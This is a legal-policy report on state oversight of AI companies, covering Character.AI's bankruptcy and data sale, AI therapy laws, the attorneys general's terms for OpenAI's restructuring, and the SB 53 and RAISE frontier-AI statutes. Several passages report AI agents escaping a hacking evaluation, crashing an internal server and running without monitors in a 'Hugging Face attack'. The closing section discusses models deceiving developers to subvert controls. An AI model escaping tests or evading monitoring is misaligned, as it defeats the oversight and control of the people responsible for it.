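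People harmed by bad advice can also sue. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes a man who alleges that ChatGPT's medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, led him to delay care until he suffered a massive pulmonary embolism. He has to prove that the advice caused his injury. A medical board in a state with a law like Pennsylvania's would not have to prove this, but it could not win him damages.

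### Laws on AI therapy and professional titles

Some states have written new rules for this problem. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. The laws differ, so "ban" describes them only loosely.

Illinois passed one of the stricter laws on AI therapy in August 2025. It allows only licensed professionals to provide therapy, and they may not let AI make therapeutic decisions or conduct therapy conversations with clients. They can still use AI for administrative work such as scheduling. The state's professional licensing department can impose penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. Nevada's 2025 law is aimed more at marketing. An AI provider that represents its system as able to provide mental health care faces a penalty of up to $15,000.

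Since January 2026, California's rules against falsely implying that someone holds a healthcare licence have applied directly to companies that develop or deploy AI systems. The rules cover what a system tells users as well as its advertising, and each prohibited use of a term is a separate violation. They would have made a case against Emilie easier, because the state would not have had to argue that a company "practises" through its software.

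It is less clear how the therapy laws apply to a general chatbot that comforts a grieving user. A regulator would have to decide when support becomes therapy, and a conversation can move from one to the other within a few messages.

These laws license professions, so they give a state no licensing power over model development. A company can train any model without a medical board's approval, provided that the product does not offer restricted services or claim a protected title in that state. The strongest order a board could realistically expect to obtain would require the developer to change how the model answers or to stop offering a particular service there.

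### What 40 attorneys general asked of a buyer

On 14 October, two days after the bankruptcy filing, the attorneys general of 39 states and the District of Columbia filed a notice in the Delaware bankruptcy court. They did not yet object to a sale, but they reserved the right to object later and to bring enforcement actions. According to Bot Mutiny, the conditions they wanted included:

- age checks that do not rely only on a birthdate the user enters;
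- restrictions on minors' open-ended chats;
- removal of characters that pose as therapists, doctors or lawyers;
- safeguards for users in a crisis;
- a privacy programme and advertising opt-outs that work across devices;
- no training of models on chats beyond what users and parents validly agreed to;
- a chance for all users to delete their data before a sale;
- an end to misleading claims about safety and about whether characters are human.

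The company had already adopted some restrictions voluntarily, but a buyer could reverse them. The attorneys general therefore wanted binding conditions before the app was sold. A state would normally get such terms only by settling or winning a consumer case, and asking for them in a bankruptcy is much quicker. But a bankruptcy judge must also consider creditors, who generally want the highest price.

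### Enforcing state law against a bankrupt company

A bankruptcy filing triggers an automatic stay, which halts most lawsuits against the debtor so that creditors cannot race each other for its assets. Section 362(b)(4) of the Bankruptcy Code makes an exception for a government enforcing its "police and regulatory power". To decide whether the exception applies, courts ask whether the government is mainly protecting the public or mainly trying to collect money for itself. Pennsylvania's request to stop a chatbot from posing as a doctor should easily qualify, and so should most of the relief Kentucky seeks under consumer law.

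The exception lets a state start or continue its case, obtain an injunction and enforce it. A court can also decide how much the company owes in penalties, but the state can collect them only by filing a claim in the bankruptcy alongside other creditors.

A state can sometimes enforce an injunction against a bankrupt company even when obeying it costs money. In *Penn Terra v. Department of Environmental Resources* (1984), the federal appeals court that covers Delaware let Pennsylvania enforce an order requiring a bankrupt coal company to repair its mine sites, even though the work would use up money that creditors wanted. The US Supreme Court set a limit in *Ohio v. Kovacs* (1985). Ohio had taken control of a polluter's site and wanted only payment for the clean-up, so the Court treated the obligation as a debt that bankruptcy could cancel. An order to remove Emilie from an app is much closer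 to the order in *Penn Terra*, because it requires the company to do something other than pay the state.

The states will probably recover less money than they hope. Kentucky's consumer law allows penalties of up to $2,000 per violation. If Kentucky has a proportionate share of the 2.1 million declared minors' accounts, it has about 28,000, and the maximum penalty at one violation per account would be roughly $57 million. The winning bids for Character Technologies' assets total about $52 million. Lenders with collateral and the costs of the bankruptcy are paid first, and in a Chapter 7 liquidation, ordinary debts are also paid before penalties that do not compensate for a loss. Kentucky may recover more from the founders, because the stay normally protects only the bankrupt company.

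A sale also makes the exception less useful. Once someone else runs the app, an injunction against Character Technologies achieves little. Bankruptcy courts can approve sales of assets "free and clear" of many old claims, so the buyer may not have to answer for what the company did. The buyer must obey state law after the sale, and Pennsylvania could sue it if Emilie claimed a licence again, but the state might have to start a new case.

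### Selling the conversations

Section 363(b)(1) of the federal Bankruptcy Code limits the sale of customers' personal information if the company had told them it would not transfer that information to outsiders and the policy was in force when it filed for bankruptcy. The sale must either be consistent with the policy or go through a review in which the court appoints a consumer privacy ombudsman to advise independently on how the sale would affect customers. The judge can then approve the sale unless someone shows that it would violate other law.

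The protection therefore depends on what the company promised. Character.AI told users in its policy, "We do not sell personal information for monetary consideration," according to Constantin's *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* (2026). But Bot Mutiny argues that the policy did not promise to keep the data from a buyer and permitted such a transfer. Both readings are possible, since a company can refuse to sell lists of users to advertisers while planning to hand over its records if someone buys the business. In October the US Trustee, the Justice Department office that oversees bankruptcies, called the policy "ambiguous" and asked for an ombudsman, according to Bot Mutiny's *DOJ Trustee Office Says Privacy Ombudsman Is Needed Over Possible Sale* (2026).

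The chatbots also made promises about privacy. *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026) quotes a "therapist" character that told testers, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me." A sentence that a model made up is unlikely to count as company policy under section 363, but it would be good evidence in a deception case, particularly if other users confided in a character that told them the same thing.

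The states had mixed success with the judge. At a hearing on 30 October, he indicated that he would overrule objections to the bidding rules. The company then published a standard contract for buyers that contained none of the states' conditions (Rijo, *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, 2026). But by 18 November the states had obtained a court-appointed monitor to review the proposed sale of user data, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *Keeping Kids Safe* (2026).

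Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a company formed in Delaware one day before Character Technologies chose it, made the opening bid of $10 million for the app. Forty-two attorneys general objected that nothing in the deal limited what the company could do with the chats and that it would not have to honour requests to delete them. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Dupré, 2026) reports that the judge let the bid open the auction only after Character Technologies agreed to reveal who was behind it. The backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

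### The 23andMe precedent

States had fought a similar sale a year earlier. The genetic testing company 23andMe filed for bankruptcy in March 2025, holding data on about 15 million customers. The court appointed a privacy ombudsman. In June, 27 states and the District of Columbia sued in the bankruptcy court, arguing that 23andMe could not sell genetic data without each customer's express consent.

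A nonprofit led by 23andMe's co-founder, Anne Wojcicki, won the bidding and paid $305 million. It promised to keep the company's privacy policies and let customers delete their data. Many of the states dropped their objections, and the judge approved the sale even though California and a few others still objected. Claims over a 2023 data breach stayed with the bankrupt company, to be paid from the money left for creditors.

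The states' pressure helped secure promises from the buyer that customers could rely on, though the states did not win a right to veto that sale. Their legal position was stronger than in Character.AI's case because a number of state laws specifically require companies to get consent before disclosing genetic data. Few states have comparable laws for chatbot conversations, even though a chat about suicidal thoughts may be more sensitive than a DNA test.

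### The auction

Smirks and Pangs won the Character.AI platform, including the brand, the app and the AI models, on 1 December with a bid of more than $32 million. Disney won certain legal claims and a non-exclusive licence to some of the company's intellectual property for $20 million. The company's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) describes the platform deal as a way to keep the app running, not a sale to a data buyer. Adults' accounts and chat histories will move to the new owner, but those of users under 18 will not.

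Excluding minors' data is a meaningful concession only if the company can identify the minors. The states argued in October that Character.AI had no adequate age checks from 2022 to 2025 and had probably recorded many children as adults. The buyer would receive those children's chats, along with models that may have learned from minors' conversations. Jones therefore wants the court to establish how the company built the models before allowing their sale.

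The judge is due to consider both sales on 7 and 8 December. He could still add some of the states' conditions to his order, which, unlike the company's announcement, would bind the buyer.

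## OpenAI's restructuring and attorneys general as overseers of charities

The attorneys general in the Character.AI bankruptcy had to ask a judge to put conditions on a sale. A year earlier, the attorneys general of Delaware and California had much more bargaining power over OpenAI because a charity controlled the company. They obtained terms on who runs OpenAI and how its directors make safety decisions. No state has yet won comparable terms from a frontier developer in court.

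### Why charities answer to the attorney general

A charity has no owners who can sue its directors for wasting money, as stockholders of an ordinary company can. Its money must serve a public purpose, but members of the public usually cannot sue over how it is spent. State law makes the attorney general responsible for overseeing charities, with the power to investigate them and sue directors who misuse their assets. The attorney general can also ask a court to stop a charity from selling its assets too cheaply, converting into a business or abandoning its purpose.

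This power can extend to a commercial company that a charity controls. In 2002 the trust that funds a Pennsylvania school for disadvantaged children planned to sell its controlling stake in the Hershey chocolate company. The state's attorney general objected, a judge temporarily blocked the sale, and the trust dropped the plan.

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most work as well as people can, benefits all of humanity. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries under Delaware law, and OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity".

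California's authority comes from a statute on charitable trustees and fundraisers, which also covers out-of-state nonprofits that do business or hold assets in California. The extent of that authority is open to argument because, under the "internal affairs doctrine", the law of the state of incorporation, here Delaware, normally governs a corporation's relationship with its directors. Critics had petitioned Bonta to act against the restructuring, and OpenAI (2025) disputed their petition in a letter to him that May, including the "purported inapplicability" of the doctrine. The eventual agreement avoided the dispute by citing California's statute for Bonta's supervisory role and Delaware law for the directors' duties.

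### From the first proposal to the October 2025 terms

Since 2019, OpenAI had run its business through a for-profit subsidiary, which its nonprofit controlled and which capped investors' returns. In 2024 it planned to end the nonprofit's control of the business. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review on 9 October 2024 and wrote to OpenAI's lawyers to request information. According to Axios' *OpenAI's for-profit plan questioned by Delaware Attorney General* (2024), billions of dollars in investment were at stake, and Jennings could in theory delay the plan by challenging it.

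OpenAI published its proposal that December. According to Not For Private Gain, a coalition that opposed the conversion, the business would become an ordinary public benefit corporation, and a separate nonprofit would focus on philanthropy, with no explicit role in AI safety. In May 2025, under pressure from both attorneys general, OpenAI changed course and said the nonprofit would stay in control. Delaware hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis to examine the revised deal.

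Bonta's office signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI on 27 October 2025, and Jennings announced a Statement of No Objection the next day. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and the business became OpenAI Group PBC. A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose charter names a public benefit. Its directors must balance that benefit against stockholders' returns and the interests of other people the company affects.

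The Foundation received about 26% of the company, a stake worth $130 billion at the time, according to CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). Its control comes from a special class of shares, Class N, that carries the right to choose OpenAI Group's directors regardless of the size of that stake.

### The safety terms

The memorandum that the California Department of Justice (2025) signed and the commitments Delaware announced largely match. The main terms that bear on safety are:

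- The Foundation alone appoints OpenAI Group's directors, and it can remove them, for as long as it holds the Class N shares.
- On safety and security issues, OpenAI Group's directors must consider only the mission. They may not consider stockholders' financial interests.
- The Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the Foundation, can require safeguards and halt a model's release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
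- The committee's chair may attend OpenAI Group's board meetings but not serve on that board. Within a year, at least one other Foundation director also had to serve only on the Foundation's board.
- The Foundation must give California at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control, a change of OpenAI Group's mission or a material cut in the Class N rights. It must also give advance notice of material changes to the committee's authority. Delaware receives advance notice of significant governance changes.
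- Senior OpenAI managers must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter, and members of a Foundation committee twice a year.

The ban on considering profit goes well beyond ordinary PBC law, which allows directors to weigh profit against the public benefit. But it does not require directors to choose the safest option. A director who sincerely believed that releasing a powerful model quickly would benefit humanity could approve the release and still satisfy the term.

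The committee's power to halt a release would not by itself have prevented the Hugging Face attack, which happened during testing. The committee also oversees safety practices in model development, so it could probably demand more secure test environments, but the memorandum does not mention stopping a test or a training run.

The notice terms have a similar gap. They cover changes to the company's structure, but nothing in the memorandum requires OpenAI to tell Bonta promptly if a model escapes. He might learn of it at a quarterly meeting, for which OpenAI must provide timely information about its operations.

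The 21-day notice doesn't give California a veto either. If Bonta objected to a change, he would have to persuade OpenAI or a court to stop it, and three weeks is very little time when Delaware's original review took more than a year. He can hire experts at the Foundation's expense, though, and a notice that omits required information doesn't start the 21-day period.

### How a state could enforce them

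California's memorandum ends only if both sides consent in writing, and disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. It sets no penalties, so Bonta would mainly ask a judge to order OpenAI to comply. That request would be straightforward if OpenAI failed to appoint the extra director or publish the annual progress report that the memorandum requires.

The duty to ignore profit is much harder to enforce. The state would need minutes, messages or testimony showing that directors had let stockholders' interests affect a safety decision. The term binds directors, but OpenAI's staff made many of the decisions that preceded the Hugging Face attack, so the state would have to show that the directors took part in those decisions or ignored the problem.

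Bonta can also use charity law itself, because the memorandum waives none of his rights. The Foundation's directors owe it duties of loyalty and care under Delaware law, which can make them liable for failing to oversee a critical risk. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let a stockholder sue the directors of an ice cream company after contaminated products killed three people. The stockholder alleged that the board had no system for monitoring food safety. An attorney general could similarly ask whether the Safety and Security Committee had any reliable way to learn that agents were escaping from tests. But directors are liable only if they acted in bad faith, for example by making no real effort to set up such a system or by knowingly ignoring warnings.

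A more drastic option is for Bonta to reopen the deal. He agreed not to object on the condition that OpenAI had given him accurate and complete information. If OpenAI withheld something important, he could argue that his promise no longer binds him. Even then, a judge would probably be reluctant to reverse a restructuring that investors have relied on, and would be more likely to order stronger oversight.

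Jennings would most likely sue in Delaware's Court of Chancery, which handles corporate governance disputes. The Foundation could sue too, because OpenAI Group's charter contains the ban on considering profit. But nearly all of the Foundation's directors also sit on OpenAI Group's board, so they would in effect be suing themselves.

### What the two offices have done since

OpenAI was the first to appeal publicly to the attorneys general over the new arrangement. Russell's *OpenAI asks AG to investigate Elon Musk's 'anti-competitive' behavior ahead of trial* reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Bonta and Jennings in April 2026 asking them to investigate Elon Musk, whom he accused of trying to interfere with "the October Agreements". Bonta's office said it was reviewing the letter. The request may make it harder for OpenAI to argue later that either official lacks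 authority over the Foundation.

After the Hugging Face attack, both offices focused on OpenAI. *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026) reported on 2 November that Jennings had served the company with an investigative subpoena, which could lead to a consumer case, a charity case or neither. Bonta's November suit names the Foundation, but apparently not under charity law.

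Neither attorney general is publicly known to have asked a court to enforce the 2025 terms. Bonta's choice of other laws makes sense because he can win penalties under the Unfair Competition Law without proving why directors made a decision. A suit over the memorandum would also raise questions about what his office had learned at its regular meetings with OpenAI before the attack.

### Has OpenAI kept its promises?

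In September 2026, Not For Private Gain (2026) compared OpenAI's conduct with each of the terms. It listed most as met or presumably met, but identified possible breaches of three: the duty to ignore profit in safety decisions, OpenAI Group's duty to provide resources to the Foundation, and the requirement that most of OpenAI Group's directors be independent.

Its evidence on safety comes mainly from OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face attack. On 27 June, OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity by agents to a hacking evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI patched it and resumed hacking evaluations on 7 July. The monitors that read a model's written reasoning did not run on the evaluations involved. This is good evidence of poor oversight, but it does not show that any director put profit first. It is also not publicly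 known whether anyone told the Safety and Security Committee about the earlier problems.

There is some evidence that the committee uses its powers. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026 in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the committee had formally requested delays to models twice and had caused other delays by asking for more information. He said the company had not resisted. The details are not public, so it is hard to tell whether the delays addressed serious dangers.

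The committee consists of part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the Foundation had hired anyone to help them oversee the business. Under the memorandum, OpenAI Group must provide the staff and resources the Foundation reasonably needs, free of charge, and the Foundation's board settles any disagreement about what it reasonably needs. The Foundation can therefore demand help for the committee without waiting for a state to sue.

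But the Foundation may not see this as its job. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in the same trial that OpenAI Group "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization". In March 2026 the Foundation planned to spend at least $1 billion over the next year. That is about 0.5% of its stake in OpenAI, which was worth close to $200 billion by September. The law generally requires private foundations to pay out about 5% a year, which here would be about $10 billion. Most of the Foundation's wealth is in OpenAI shares, so spending that much would probably mean selling some of them.

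### Did the attorneys general concede too much?

Critics of the deal argue that the nonprofit gave up real rights in return for promises that are difficult to enforce. The deal removed the cap on investors' returns, so they can now keep gains that would once have gone to the nonprofit. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business. The nonprofit's board tried once, in November 2023, when it fired Sam Altman, but employees and investors revolted and he was back within days with a largely new board.

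Overlapping boards make such a confrontation even less likely now. The Foundation met the deadline for a second separate director by appointing the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano on 9 September 2026. Nine of its 11 directors still sit on both boards, according to the campaign website *OpenAI Report Card*, which also objects to directors' outside investments. For example, about two months after the memorandum, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras, in which Altman and another director, Adam D'Angelo, held shares.

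The attorneys general compare the deal with OpenAI's original 2024 plan, under which the nonprofit would have lost control of the business and had no safety role. Bonta said his office had secured concessions that would protect charitable assets and prioritise safety (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan*, 2025). Delaware senator Chris Coons, another supporter, said the deal kept a nonprofit in charge while giving OpenAI the flexibility to compete (Office of Senator Chris Coons, *Senator Coons statement on Delaware agreement with OpenAI*, 2025).

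That comparison is fair but limited. If the attorneys general had sued to block the restructuring, they might have lost, and a court might not have given them a safety committee with power over releases. But they could probably have asked for more independence on the board. The arrangement relies on one board to supervise the other, so having nine shared directors is a serious weakness, and the two separate directors cannot outvote them.

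The attorneys general have less leverage now that the restructuring is complete. OpenAI's planned public offering could restore some of it. If the offering required a material change to the Class N rights, the Foundation would have to notify California first. An open dispute with an attorney general could also worry investors.

### Developers that no charity controls

Charity law applies to OpenAI because a charity holds a stake in the business and controls it. A promise to benefit the public doesn't make a company a charity. California's charity statute covers "public benefit corporations", but in California that term means a type of nonprofit. A Delaware public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company, and its assets don't belong to the public.

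Anthropic is a Delaware PBC, so a state could not use its charity powers to stop the company from selling its business or changing its mission. Delaware law lets stockholders sue to enforce the company's duty to balance profit with the public benefit, but generally only if together they own at least 2% of the shares. The attorney general has no comparable right to sue on the public's behalf.

Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and can elect a majority of its board. Anthropic calls it a purpose trust, meaning that it serves an aim rather than particular people. Attorneys general supervise charitable trusts, and one could argue that this trust qualifies because benefiting humanity is a charitable purpose, though the argument appears to be untested. Even if it succeeded, an attorney general could at most ask a court to make the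 trustees do their job, because the trust holds voting rights, not Anthropic's models or money. Large enough majorities of stockholders can also change the trust's rules without the trustees' consent.

Google and Meta are ordinary for-profit companies, and charity law gives states no authority over their AI work. A state can supervise a foundation that such a company funds, but its authority covers only the foundation's own assets. Musk's xAI started as a Nevada PBC in 2023 and gave up that status the following year. Because no charity controlled xAI, it could make the change without the kind of review OpenAI faced.

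Delaware's attorney general can also ask the Court of Chancery to revoke the charter of a company incorporated there for abusing its corporate powers. Anthropic and Google's parent, Alphabet, are both incorporated in Delaware. Revocation would threaten a company's legal existence, so a court would be very unlikely to order it over a disputed safety decision.

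## The frontier AI statutes of California and New York

Charity law applies to OpenAI because of who controls it, but California and New York also have laws written for frontier developers, whoever owns them. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, unless Congress overrides it first, as some bills propose. Both laws require the largest developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and let the attorney general seek penalties from a developer that does not. Neither law requires a company to get the state's approval before training or releasing a model.

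Both laws are compromises. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a stronger bill, SB 1047, which would have required annual outside audits and a kill switch, according to Mission Local. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, then wrote SB 53, which lawmakers narrowed further. The cuts included independent audits starting in 2030 and the attorney general's power to adjust definitions by regulation, according to a California Assembly analysis.

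New York's legislature passed the tougher RAISE Act in June 2025. The original text would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after negotiating amendments, and she signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, from the law firm Wiley. The amendments replaced the original text with one based closely on SB 53, so descriptions of the act from 2025 are out of date.

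Illinois has since enacted a similar law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that the bill added an independent audit of whether developers follow their own policies.

### Which developers the laws cover

The two states use the same thresholds. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used in any later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is a company that has trained such a model or begun to. It counts as "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

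Because affiliates' revenue counts, Google DeepMind qualifies as a large developer through its parent company. But a start-up that raised billions of dollars and trained a frontier model without selling anything would not have to publish a safety framework. It would still have to report serious incidents, publish basic facts about a model on release, and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. However, the main penalty sections of both acts apply only to large developers, so the start-up would not face those fines if it broke these rules.

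The definitions seem to exclude deployers, meaning businesses that use or resell someone else's model. They depend on how much computing power the company itself used, so a hospital that fine-tuned an existing model would not normally become a frontier developer. New York's act applies to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state, which includes a California company's chatbot if New Yorkers use it.

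### What the laws require

Both laws address catastrophic risk, which they define narrowly as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of a few listed things, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control. Most of the harms in the October suits against OpenAI, such as a chatbot encouraging a teenager's suicide, fall outside this definition.

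A large developer's framework must cover ten subjects, including how the developer identifies dangerous capabilities, uses outside evaluators, secures unreleased models and manages the risks of using its models internally. But the developer largely decides what to promise on each subject. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that SB 53 requires companies to "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. A developer can also weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

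The table compares the main terms of SB 53 as signed (GovBuddy, *SB 53*) and the RAISE Act as amended (New York State Senate, 2026).

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Frontier model | More than 10^26 operations | Same |
| Large frontier developer | More than $500 million in annual revenue | Same |
| Safety framework | Large developers must publish it, follow it and review it yearly | Same |
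| Risks from internal use | Summary of any assessment every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses | Same, but the state must agree to another schedule |
| Critical safety incident | Report within 15 days of discovery | Report within 72 hours of determining, or having facts to reasonably believe, that it happened |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | Tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours | Same |
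| Who receives incident reports | Governor's Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Whistleblowers | Protection for employees who handle safety risks | No provision |
| Registration | None | Disclosure statement and fees for large developers |
| Who can sue | Attorney general for penalties; employees over retaliation | Attorney general |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |

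New York's reporting period is much shorter than California's, and it can start before the company has formally decided that an incident occurred. This matters if engineers see the evidence days before their managers agree that it shows an incident.

### Whistleblowers

Attorneys general need employees to come forward because neither act includes routine inspections. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that California will have to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions to learn whether companies comply.

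SB 53 bans a frontier developer from retaliating against a "covered employee" who reports a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The employee can report to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. In a retaliation suit, once the employee shows that the report contributed to their dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

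But a covered employee must be responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. An engineer who maintains servers and notices an escaped AI agent might not qualify. SB 53 preserves California's general whistleblower law, which protects other employees who report what they reasonably believe is a violation of law. The gap therefore matters most when someone reports a danger that does not break any law.

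The amended RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, so employees in New York must rely on the state's Labor Law. Section 740 of that law protects employees who report suspected violations or substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety. For such reports, it may protect an ordinary engineer better than California's specialised law does.

### New York's office for frontier AI

The RAISE Act creates an office within New York's Department of Financial Services, which regulates insurers and banks. The office carries out the act and reports to the department's head, the superintendent of financial services.

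Under the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement covers the company's names, addresses, contacts and owners. The company must renew it every two years, or sooner if ownership of the model or other reported information changes, and the office must publish a list of the developers that have filed. The requirement differs from a licence because the act does not let the office reject a statement on the grounds that it considers the company's models unsafe, or suspend a company after an accident.

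A privately held developer must name everyone who owns at least 5% of it, but a publicly traded one need only name owners of 50% or more. While OpenAI remains private, it would have to name the OpenAI Foundation, which received about 26% of the company in 2025. If OpenAI went public, it might have no owner large enough to name.

The large developers must also share the cost of running the office. Few companies meet the thresholds, so each could receive a substantial bill, though the act doesn't set the amount. These payments let the office fund technical staff without competing for general tax revenue.

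A company that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, which the office itself can impose after a hearing. OpenAI, which earns $50 billion a year, makes that much in less than a second. A more serious threat is section 63(12) of New York's Executive Law, which lets the attorney general seek an injunction against repeated or persistent illegal conduct in business. A developer that operated for months without filing could plausibly be a target, though it could end the violation by submitting the statement and paying what it owed.

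The office's power to make rules matters more than its power to collect forms. It can adopt rules to implement the act and consider additional reporting or publication requirements, such as follow-up information after an incident. An initial incident report has to include little more than the date, a short description and the reason the event qualifies. A New York rule could require the company to explain later how a model escaped, what its monitors missed and what it has fixed. California's Office of Emergency Services has no comparable general power under SB 53, though it can accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting standard.

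A rule cannot change the act's definition of a critical safety incident, although the office could perhaps require separate reports on less serious events. A rule that banned a model until it passed a state test would look more like a licensing requirement, which lawmakers did not enact, and developers would probably challenge it.

The office reviews the incident reports it receives, can share them with other government bodies, and must consider sending them to the attorney general where appropriate. From 2028 it will publish an annual report with anonymised information. The act does not authorise the office to inspect a model or subpoena a developer's internal records, so an investigation would probably depend on the attorney general.

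This makes the superintendent a supervisor of AI developers only in a limited sense. The department's insurance powers still apply only to insurers, and its authority over developers comes from the RAISE Act. New York has mostly added a disclosure office to an existing agency. The arrangement could still help insurance regulation. If an incident report revealed a flaw in a model that many insurers used, the superintendent would be well placed to ask them about it, subject to the limits on sharing confidential reports.

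### When a developer breaks its own framework

Suppose a large developer says in its published framework that outside evaluators will test every new model's hacking ability before release. The company skips the test to meet a launch date, then states in its transparency report that it followed the framework.

Under SB 53, California's attorney general would have to prove what the company promised in its framework and what it did. He would not need to show that anyone was hurt, that a customer was misled, or that the model was dangerous. The broken promise is one violation, and the false statement could be another unless it was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances. The maximum penalty for two violations is $2 million, equal to about 20 minutes of OpenAI's revenue.

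SB 53 does not authorize the attorney general to seek an injunction for these violations, but he could probably seek one under the "unlawful" branch of California's Unfair Competition Law, because SB 53 expressly leaves existing remedies in place. A judge could then order the developer to complete the missing test. That order would be much narrower than the halt Florida wants, because it would require only a test the company had already promised to complete.

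The same facts could support a deception claim without SB 53. The attorney general would argue that the framework and the report were likely to mislead the public, which falls under the "fraudulent" branch. At $2,500 per violation, he would need 800 violations to match the $2 million available under SB 53. If the company had repeated the promise in sales documents sent to thousands of business customers, and a court counted each document as a separate violation, the older law could produce the larger penalty.

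But the deception claim is harder to prove. Few customers read a long technical policy, so the company would argue that the framework did not affect what anyone bought. A company can also break a promise that was not false when it was made. The transparency report is better evidence because it describes something that has already happened, and the company's records should show whether it is accurate.

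From January, New York's attorney general could bring a similar pair of claims. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1424* (2026) confirms that the RAISE Act's duties add to those under other laws. The state could also argue that skipping the test was unfair under its newly amended consumer law. Consumers cannot sue under the RAISE Act itself.

SB 53 and the RAISE Act give developers a reason to write vague frameworks. An attorney general can more easily enforce a promise that three named laboratories will test a model than a promise of "appropriate" testing. Even "monitoring" is ambiguous. According to Johnson, the evaluator METR told Congress that many frontier companies mainly use other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or rely on prompts to restrain them. A company could say that an AI monitor satisfies its framework, while a state might argue that the public would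 expect human supervision.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, about a month after SB 53 took effect, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had rated the model's cybersecurity risk as high, and the group said the company's framework therefore required extra safeguards against misbehaviour by the model itself. OpenAI read the framework as requiring them only if a model could also work autonomously for long periods, and said it believed it had complied.

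The attorney general's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing California's AI laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. It has announced no action over the model. The case would have been a useful test of who decides what an ambiguous framework means. The duty to follow a framework will be weak if courts routinely accept the developer's reading of it.

No attorney general is publicly known to have obtained a penalty under SB 53. The number of critical safety incidents companies have reported is also not publicly known, because the reports are exempt from California's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services must begin publishing anonymised annual summaries in 2027, and the attorney general must do the same for whistleblower reports. Mission Local reported that Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, chair of the state Assembly's privacy committee, said at a hearing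 in August 2026 that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

### Did the Hugging Face attack break SB 53?

At the same hearing, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said that the July attack on Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold" for an incident report. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains why the law might not cover the attack. Three of the four types of critical safety incident require actual harm, such as an injury or the results of a catastrophe. The attack injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage.

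The fourth type, which requires no injury, covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. The deception must occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. Arnold and Llerena thought the attack might meet the first parts of this definition, since OpenAI was testing the models' hacking skills and was not trying to make them deceive the company. They considered the increase in catastrophic risk the hardest part to prove.

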